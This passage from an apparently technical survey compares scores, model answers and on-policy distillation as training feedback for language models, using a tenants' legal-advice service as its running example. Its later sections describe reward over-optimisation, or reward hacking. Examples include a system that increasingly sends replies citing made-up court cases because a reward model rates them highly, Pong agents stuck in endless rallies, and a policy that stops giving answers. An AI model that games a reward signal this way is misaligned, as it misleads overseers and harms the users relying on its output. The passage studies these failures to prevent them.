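For text, a trainer can get a more useful estimate by measuring $p$ directly. At 2 minutes per score, the tenants' service can have its lawyer score 30 attempts at one question in an hour. If none is acceptable, the success rate is probably below 10%, because a 10% rate would produce at least one success about 96% of the time. At that rate, finding one good reply takes ten scores on average, or 20 minutes, which is how long the lawyer needs to write a model answer herself. If the rate is lower, she can get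 a good example faster by writing it.

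## What single scores teach a language model, compared with model answers

Worst-case formulas are little help with text, so researchers have also tried counting the bits of information in each kind of feedback. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model answer contains hundreds of bits, while a right-or-wrong score contains at most one. Yet training on scores has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming.

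### Bits per attempt

The best-known version of this argument is in *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. A model that trains on existing text learns something from every token. Its average loss on such text is usually around 1 bit per token, so a 500-token model answer carries roughly 500 bits. If the model instead writes its own answer and receives only a grade of right or wrong, it gets at most 1 bit, however long the answer is.

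The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled response more likely. That direction depends only on the response and the model's parameters, so the learner can compute it without the overseer. All the information about the overseer's preferences therefore comes through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$ different values, each scored response provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits of that information, or about 3.3 bits for a grade from 1 to 10.

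Most scores carry less than the maximum. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a right-or-wrong score carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.08 when it is 1 in 100 or 99 in 100, and nothing when the model always fails. *LoRA Without Regret* limits the claim to policy-gradient methods. A learner that also trained itself to predict how its environment responds could get more out of the same attempt.

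In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so its scores contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Its 5.3 million attempts therefore produced at most 5.3 million bits of scores, about as much information as a few dozen novels contain at 1 bit per token.

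By the same count, the tenants' lawyer would provide about 150,000 bits by writing 300 model answers of 500 tokens each, and at most 3,000 bits by giving 3,000 scores. The count is an upper limit on what the system could learn from her. It also includes information that is not worth learning, since many of the bits in a written answer reflect her choice of words, as Wu and colleagues noted about summaries.

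### Storing the lesson in a small adapter

If scores carry so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Schulman and his colleagues tested this with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ in the network and adds a trainable correction:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix, $A$ is a short, wide one and $\gamma$ is a constant. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192.

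A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports measuring the same figure for an adapter on a smaller model and notes that the true capacity may be higher. A rank-1 adapter therefore has room for about 6 million bits, far more than the 320,000 bits in the scores.

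On two sets of mathematics problems, the rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. *Tina*, which trained adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, also matched and sometimes beat reasoning models built on the same base. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

These results fit the bit-counting argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that a good model needs only a small change. To tell the two apart, Gernitis trained one model with rewards given per response, per reasoning step and per token in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project at Stanford. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning with all three, although the per-token reward should have needed a higher rank if capacity has to match the information in the feedback. Gernitis concluded that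 the bit-counting argument was false.

That conclusion is too strong. Each run used 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or up to about 2.5 million tokens. The smallest adapter, at rank 1, has roughly a million parameters for his model and can store about 2 million bits. Even at 1 bit per token, the densest feedback would have supplied only slightly more than that, so the experiment could not have exposed a shortage of capacity.

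Rank can still matter for other reasons. In the low-budget experiments of *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), adapters of rank 256 changed the randomness of a model's outputs up to three times as much as adapters of rank 8. One model found more solutions as a result, but another, which already specialised in mathematics, shifted to short answers and got worse.

### Thirteen parameters

Even a rank-1 adapter needs a separate row and column for every weight matrix. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with TinyLoRA, which fixes a few random directions in which each matrix can move and trains only how far to move along each one. Many matrices can share the same trained distances, so TinyLoRA can train as few as one parameter.

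The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. The model went through the set three times and made four attempts at each problem on each pass, or 90,000 attempts in all, and a program checked the final answers. Other runs trained on model answers instead. For each size of update, the researchers tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three repeats. They reported 76% accuracy for the untrained model.

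| What the model trained on | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 91% | 95% |
| Model answers | 83% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. Training on model answers worked best with at least a million parameters.

The baseline is doubtful, however. A table elsewhere in the paper gives the untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K and lists 76.0% for a smaller, three-billion-parameter model. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters added about 3 points instead of 15, and training on model answers made the model worse. The higher figure comes from another group's evaluation, which may have used different prompts, so it's unclear which baseline applies to this experiment.

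Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of questions. Its average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when they trained only 13 parameters, and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

The proposed explanation is that scores separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Over many attempts, the updates for and against an irrelevant feature cancel out, as they do for pointless detours. A written solution doesn't show which features mattered, so the model has to learn them all, and thirteen parameters can't store that much.

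Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. Qwen models may have seen similar problems before, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters to reach the same accuracy. The experiment also changed both the kind of feedback and the source of the text. With scores, the model learned from its own attempts, while the model answers were fixed texts that it had not produced during training.

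### Why so little information goes so far

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that training on scores uses computing very inefficiently. A model that trains on existing text gets up to 16 bits of information from each token early on, and about 3 bits for most of its training. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before it gets a single score, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord estimates that, for the same amount of computing, training on scores provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as training on text does.

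Low success rates make this worse, because a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 gets about 0.01 bits per score. Some versions of the argument give misleading results when success rates are high. They measure the information in a label by $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and compare it with $H(p)$ for a score. At $p = 0.9$ this gives 0.15 bits for the label and 0.47 for the score, which wrongly implies that "right" or "wrong" can be more informative than the answer itself.

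A comparison of the information provided by a label and a score should use the average over all cases for both, not one particular case for the label. In the fox example, the learner gave the four labels probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If those are also its beliefs about which label is right, being told the label provides 1.57 bits on average, and a score for one guess provides 0.82. With only two labels, being told the label and getting a score provide the same amount of information.

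Scores are nearly worthless while a model almost always fails. How much of training this affects depends on how we measure progress. If every tenfold rise in the success rate takes equal effort, the model spends most of its training almost always failing. But scaling laws describe losses, and if every tenfold fall in the error rate takes equal effort, much of the work comes after the model reaches 90% success. Scores become less informative there too, but successes are no longer rare.

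One answer to the inefficiency argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in next-token training concerns details that have no bearing on success, while a score measures success directly. This would explain why a few hundred updates can transform an already competent model, and why the improvement stays close to the scored tasks. It would also explain why scores are a hopeless way to teach a language from scratch, which takes far more bits. Ord accepts part of this, noting that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value.

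This answer is only partly right, because the update from a single score also reinforces irrelevant detail. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 is the same as imitating the model's own correct answers. A single score is therefore a noisy signal, though averaging thousands of them may remove the noise.

AI capabilities have kept improving despite the low information rate. When Ord wrote, the length of task that AI could complete half the time was doubling every 7 months, according to the evaluation group METR, and capabilities kept rising fast through 2026. These gains came partly from better starting models and more computing, so they don't show how much the scores contributed. They also don't refute Ord's main prediction, that models trained this way would improve less outside the areas they trained on, because METR's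 figure is for research engineering tasks, which are close to the software work that developers chose for extra training.

### Scoring every token of the learner's own output

Feedback is *on-policy* if it concerns outputs that the current learner produced. Scores are usually on-policy but sparse, while model answers give feedback on every token of a text that the learner might never have written. *On-policy distillation* gives feedback on every token of the learner's own outputs.

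| Training method | Who writes the text | What receives feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Someone else | Every token |
| Scores | The learner | The whole response |
| On-policy distillation | The learner | Every token |

The learner writes a response, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for token $y_t$ is

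$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If the learner gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.5.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) includes a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The learner model treated it as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A single score would have penalised all the words equally.

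The lab also cites the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The starting model, which had trained on a teacher's written answers, scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 processor hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

For a closer comparison, the lab trained a model on scores and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computing. But the teacher had first needed to find the good strategies by trial, and distillation did not reduce the computing needed for that search.

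Having a teacher grade every token can also help a learner improve a lot from only a few prompts. In another test, the learner made 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem with this kind of grading and came close to the teacher's AIME score. A model trained repeatedly on one problem with right-or-wrong scores often only memorises the answer.

According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, public reports on several recent models describe on-policy distillation or something close to it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, found that the teacher and learner must have compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the learner has not already met in training, not just a higher test score.

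The distillation formula doesn't include the overseer's judgement, so the learner copies the teacher's faults along with its skills. In Gernitis's experiments, right-or-wrong scores raised accuracy from 37.5% to about 52%, while distillation reached only 43% despite providing far more feedback. He also tested a per-step reward from a model that judged whether each step looked plausible. With this reward, accuracy rose to 48% and then fell to zero, because the learner wrote more and more steps and stopped giving answers.

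An overseer with no stronger model can use a version of the method in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a worked solution in its prompt. The tenants' service could show its lawyer's answer to one copy of the model and have that copy grade, word by word, a reply that another copy wrote without seeing the answer. The lawyer's 300 answers would then provide dense feedback on the system's own replies, as long as the model can recognise how those replies differ from hers.

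### What training makes a model forget

Fine-tuning on a new task can damage old abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. The model answers came from a larger Llama model, and a checker had removed the wrong ones. The table gives their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means the other abilities improved slightly.

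| Trained on | Instructions: gain / loss elsewhere | General knowledge: gain / loss elsewhere | Arithmetic puzzles: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Scores, with REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Scores, with GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

The difference may not come from the scores, because the two methods also differ in who wrote the text. Chen and colleagues separated these effects by training the model on correct answers it had written itself. The model still forgot a lot when they collected the answers once, before training. When they collected a new batch at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as it did from the larger model's answers.

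Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion with four methods on a set of science questions.

| Source of the text | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current outputs | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| A fixed set from elsewhere | More forgetting | More forgetting |

Learning from failures had little effect on forgetting, but training on the model's current outputs greatly reduced it. The proposed explanation is that a model learning from its own outputs shifts probability among responses it already gives, while training on someone else's text can change it much more. In experiments with language models, the distance between the old and new policies on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found exceptions to this relationship in their own tests.

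Complete labels can cause even less forgetting than scores if the trainer chooses them well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The network forgot more with arbitrary correct labels than with scores, but it forgot less than with scores when the labels kept its existing preferences among the correct options. They could calculate these ideal labels only because there were just ten possible labels. For essays, a trainer can instead choose, from several good answers, the one the model was most likely to write.

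The wording of training examples also contributes to forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier in which several labels have the same meaning but differ in style. Training on correct examples still caused forgetting, because fitting their style shifted the boundary between meanings. Exact training on scores, without random sampling, avoided this, but sampling brought back some of the error. This agrees with the experiments on larger models, since a model's own answers are already in its own style.

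Distillation can sometimes restore skills that a model loses in further training. *On-Policy Distillation* reports on a model trained on a company's internal documents mixed with ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the model's own earlier version then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the score on company questions to 41%.

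### New abilities and more reliable ones

Training on scores makes models succeed more often, but it may not widen the range of problems they can solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. The original models could solve many problems that the trained ones could not, while the reverse was true of very few problems.

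Most of the gain came from problems that the original model solved occasionally and the trained model solved over 90% of the time. Models that imitated a stronger teacher did solve more problems than the originals, even when each model had many attempts. This fits the information argument, because a teacher's text can contain a method that the learner would never have found, while a score can only be used to select among answers the learner wrote.

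For someone who makes only one attempt, though, a jump in success rate from 1% to 90% is as useful as a new ability. The finding also depends on the training methods Yue and colleagues tested. They point out that AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, discovered strategies that people had not. They suggest that better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps and harder problems might let language models do the same.

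Combining familiar skills in new ways is a stricter test. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found that training on model answers with written-out reasoning didn't make a model better at this. Adding GRPO afterwards didn't raise its performance above the level reached with plain model answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on scores did better on unfamiliar problems than models trained on examples. Both findings can be true if training on scores helps a model apply its existing skills more widely without giving it new ones.

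### What 3,000 scores can shape

For the tenants' service, scores are a suitable way to stop the system from inventing deadlines. The system invents a deadline in 2% of its replies, so it can already write replies without invented deadlines. At that rate, each score carries 0.14 bits of information about the fault, and 3,000 scores carry about 420 bits. That is twice the 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters, although nobody has shown that such a small update would be enough for legal advice.

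However, 3,000 right-or-wrong scores could not teach the system all the real deadlines if there are 500 of them, each anywhere from 1 to 365 days. The deadlines contain about 4,300 bits, and each score carries at most one. The system would also have to guess each deadline before a score could confirm it. A typed table of a few pages could list all 500.

The size of the update also affects how far good scores on the training questions will extend to new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's average reward on new prompts falls below its average on the training prompts by at most

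$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where rewards run from 0 to 1, $m$ is the number of prompts, $n$ is the number of scored attempts at each and $C$ is the size of the update in bits. To keep $C$ small, they trained a large adapter on scores and then used on-policy distillation to transfer its abilities to a tiny one. The tiny versions kept 84–97% of the accuracy, and the guarantees came within 6 to 11 points of their measured performance.

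For a 208-bit update, scoring the finished system once on each of 3,000 questions limits the drop to 33 points with 95% confidence. Scoring it ten times on each of 300 questions limits the drop only to 68 points, so using more questions helps more than repeating the same ones. The formula gives no guarantee for an ordinary rank-1 adapter. If the lawyer instead scores the finished system on 3,000 questions not used in training, the margin is about 2 points, whatever the size of the update.

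These guarantees apply to a system after training, and training may need far more scores than we would expect from the bits. Hu and colleagues' small model needed about 200 scores for a single problem. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 to train their 13 parameters, all from an automatic checker. The lawyer would need 3,000 hours to give that many at 2 minutes each.

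## Building a substitute scorer from a limited number of scores

The tenants' lawyer can't give 90,000 scores, but the service can use the ones she does give to train a reward model that predicts her scores. Scoring another reply then takes a fraction of a second of computing instead of two minutes of her time. The predictions are most reliable for replies like those she has already scored, but training the system against the reward model tends to move it towards replies unlike the ones she scored.

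### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The system writes outputs, and the overseer scores some of them or compares them in pairs.
2. The trainer fits a reward model to all the judgements so far.
3. The system trains against the reward model's predictions, usually with a policy gradient.
4. The overseer judges some of the new outputs, and the trainer returns to step 2.

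Many trainers ask for comparisons, because they cancel some of the noise in absolute scores. To get scores back out of them, trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output $y$ has a hidden score $r(y)$, and that the overseer prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

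Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning in the same way.

The trainer adjusts the network to minimise $-\log P$ for the choices the overseer made. Suppose the reward model scores two replies 2 and 1. If the lawyer prefers the first, as predicted, its score gets an upward push of 0.27 and the other gets an equal downward push. If she prefers the second, the pushes reverse direction and increase to 0.73, so the model changes most in response to choices it predicted badly. Adding the same number to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores, like the comparisons used to fit them, don't show whether either reply is good enough to send.

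A reward model lowers the cost of each score, so a service that had the budget for one human score per question can now have 1,000 attempts at each question scored. The learner still gets bandit feedback, because nobody can run the reward model on every possible essay. The learner writes one output at a time, gets one number for it and has to explore.

### Feedback on less than 1% of an agent's experience

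Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the loop could work on hard tasks with little human time. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without giving the agents the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds to pick the better clip in each pair. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment.

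With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour with 900 comparisons, although nobody had a formula for a good backflip.

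People sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 5 implies only one such mistake in 150 comparisons, so each mistake would distort the scores badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random.

Step 4 of the loop mattered a great deal. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards, and the agent maximised that part.

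In his essays on AI oversight, Christiano calls training *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* when most episodes, or complete attempts at a task, carry no score. The aim is to make it practical to use an overseer whose judgments take a lot of resources. If judging an attempt takes 1,000 times the resources of making one, scoring every attempt raises the total about a thousandfold, while scoring one in 10,000 adds 10%. The learner can still use the unscored attempts to learn which situations arise and what its actions lead to.

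Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested a case where the reward was available only in certain settings, such as when a supervisor is present. Their method treated the agent's own behaviour in those settings as a demonstration and inferred from it what the agent should aim for elsewhere. This worked better than fitting a reward model directly to the scored attempts, so direct fitting isn't always the best use of a few scores.

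### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

*Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the predicted score still rises while the outputs get worse in the overseer's real judgement. A reward model that is nearly always right can cause it, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the quality of the system's replies averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and one reply in 1,000 cites a court case that doesn't exist. The reward model scores ordinary replies perfectly, but it gives 6 to a reply with a made-up case because the lawyer liked replies with citations. She would give that reply −3. If she has judged 300 replies, there is a 74% chance that none of them contained a made-up case, in which case nothing in her scores contradicts the 6. Now suppose the system writes several replies to each question and sends the one with the highest predicted score.

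| Replies written per question | Chance of sending a made-up case | Average predicted score | Average score from the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.0 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 6.0 | −3.0 |

Selection works well at first, because good replies are far more common than made-up cases. Later, each tenfold increase in attempts improves the best ordinary reply only slightly, but makes the attempts much more likely to include a made-up case. The reward model's error rate stays at one reply in 1,000, but the system sends the wrongly scored reply more often. A policy gradient has the same effect, because a high predicted score for one made-up case makes the next more likely.

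The substitute scorer's largest remaining errors are usually on outputs the overseer never scored, because a score would have exposed them, so its accuracy on past judgements is a poor guide to what will happen in training.

Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score and so ranks outputs exactly as the overseer would. Random errors unrelated to quality reduce the gain without reversing it. If they vary as much as quality does, and both are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 replies averages a predicted score of 4.6 and a true score of 2.3. Half the apparent gain is error, but the true score is still higher than the average of 1.8 for the best of 100. True scores decline only if errors are unusually large among the outputs with the highest predicted scores. The same paper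 mentions an analysis that found other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery.

### The measured curves

Measuring over-optimisation takes far more judgements than people can supply. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of the human overseer, trained other reward models on its labels, and tracked both scores as a policy trained against the substitutes. They measured how far the policy $\pi$ had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

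$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is 0 for an unchanged policy, and 4.6 for one that has become 100 times as likely to write each of the replies it now gives. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Whatever the two constants are, a policy at twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 92% of the best gain, and one at four times the divergence keeps 61%. At about 7.4 times, the whole gain has gone. A trainer who stops slightly late therefore loses little, if the formula holds for their task.

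A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the substitute's score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. The penalty can keep a policy from moving too far, but it doesn't improve the direction in which the policy moves.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for response length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

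### How much training the comparisons can support

The 2022 experiments didn't yield a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible output has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

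$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The reasoning behind the second term is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The highest of $N$ normally distributed values grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. With an invented $p$ of 1%, the limits are:

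| Comparisons | Largest useful KL divergence | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained substitutes with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. This close fit is surprising, because the theory treats the qualities of different outputs as independent, while a real reward model is useful precisely because it generalises from one reply to another.

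The theory also assumes that nobody uses earlier answers to decide which outputs to compare next. A trainer who asks the overseer to compare the improved system's outputs violates that assumption and might beat the limit.

### Training until it goes wrong, then asking again

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this repeated approach on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories for Claude Opus 4.1 to judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments for Claude Opus 4.5 to judge. The larger models stood in for scarce human experts and gave a written assessment as well as a score. In each task, the substitute scorer was a copy of the smaller model.

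Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. In the table, these gains are the 100% level.

| Substitute scorer | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with written rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
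| Small model fine-tuned on fewer assessments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Small model fine-tuned on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

To make the rubrics, the expert model turned about ten graded outputs into marking instructions. The system trained for 50 steps, and then the expert judged 100 randomly chosen outputs to check whether their real quality had fallen. If it had, the researchers stopped training and wrote new rubrics from fresh judgements. They used most of the expert's judgements for these checks and for choosing between rubrics. Performance hardly improved after the first revision, and for research plans the rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt. The damage was also hard to reverse once a policy had over-optimised.

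Fine-tuning made the substitute much harder to exploit. For stories, the version that used the least data trained the small model to reproduce 3,000 of the expert's written assessments, plus 1,500 new ones every 500 training steps. The version that used the most began with 20,000 and added 10,000 every 800 steps. When the researchers used the larger amount but kept only the scores, over-optimisation began within 200 steps every time. Written feedback without the scores worked as well as both together. The lawyer might therefore do better to give fewer scores with reasons than more scores without them, although reasons take her much longer.

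Ye and Benton also looked for a warning sign. A small policy-gradient step changes the probability of a reply $y$ by about $\eta\,\pi(y)\,A_{\text{sub}}(y)$, where $A_{\text{sub}}$ is its advantage according to the substitute and $\eta$ is the step size. The expert's average score therefore changes by about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(y)\,A_{\text{sub}}(y)\big],$$

which is positive as long as the two scorers tend to favour the same replies. Their agreement fell during training, and fell fastest with the substitutes that were easiest to exploit. But measuring it precisely took about 1,000 expert judgements, and the expert's score sometimes fell while the agreement was still positive. The study made only one or two runs of each method, and a human expert's judgements may be harder for a small model to learn than another model's.

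The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that reward models that reason in words before scoring do better on test comparisons, but this advantage often reverses when a policy trains against them.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their predictions. The predictions tend to be close together for familiar outputs and far apart for strange ones, so using the lowest gives strange outputs lower scores. This wouldn't have prevented the made-up court cases if every reward model had learned from the lawyer's scores that citations are good.

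### Choosing which outputs to compare

Some pairs of responses should be more useful to compare than others, which matters when the overseer can compare only a few. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit from choosing which pairs to compare. The Google DeepMind system it describes wrote 16 responses to each prompt and gave its reward model 100 alternative final stages, whose predictions differ where the data leave the answer uncertain. It then requested a comparison of the pair on which those predictions varied most. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, it would skip comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and request a comparison of "positive" with "Neutral."

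With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new method matched a standard method that used 200,000. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the new method also kept collecting comparisons as the model improved, while the standard method compared only responses from the untrained model. A larger reward model simulated the human choices and judged the results. The paper extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons.

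*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs over using random ones in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection method also took about 20 times as long per cycle. The extra time is a strong objection when an AI judge supplies the comparisons, but a weaker one when a lawyer spends minutes on each. The clearest benefit was for a small Gemma model that sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs.

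The same experiments showed over-optimisation. With the weakest judge, trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions, while their accuracy on standard tests fell by over 10 points.

Studies differ in how they choose pairs. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts on which the model was least sure what to write, then the pairs with the widest predicted gap in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also favours wide gaps, whereas *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, on the grounds that they are the most ambiguous.

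When reward models predict a near-tie on average, the outputs may be equally good or the models may disagree. If three models all give the first output a 50% chance of winning, the outputs may be equally good, and the overseer's choice will be little better than a coin toss. If they give it 10%, 50% and 90%, the average is the same, but the overseer's choice will show which of them is wrong. Selecting comparisons by disagreement picks out the second case. This is a good argument for the method, but the evidence is uneven. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three reward models in 2017 and found that it worsened performance on some tasks, and Ye and Benton gained nothing from selecting the examples for their rubrics. A trainer should at least compare any cleverer rule with random selection.

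### Whether the system's own outputs are enough

The simplest plan is *greedy* collection, which compares whatever the current policy writes and adds no deliberate exploration. The learner that settled on "wolf" and never tried "fox" shows how this can fail. Yet *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that it can be enough when training ties the policy to its starting point by the rule

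$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta \hat r(x,y)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted score and $\eta$ now sets how strongly the policy follows it.

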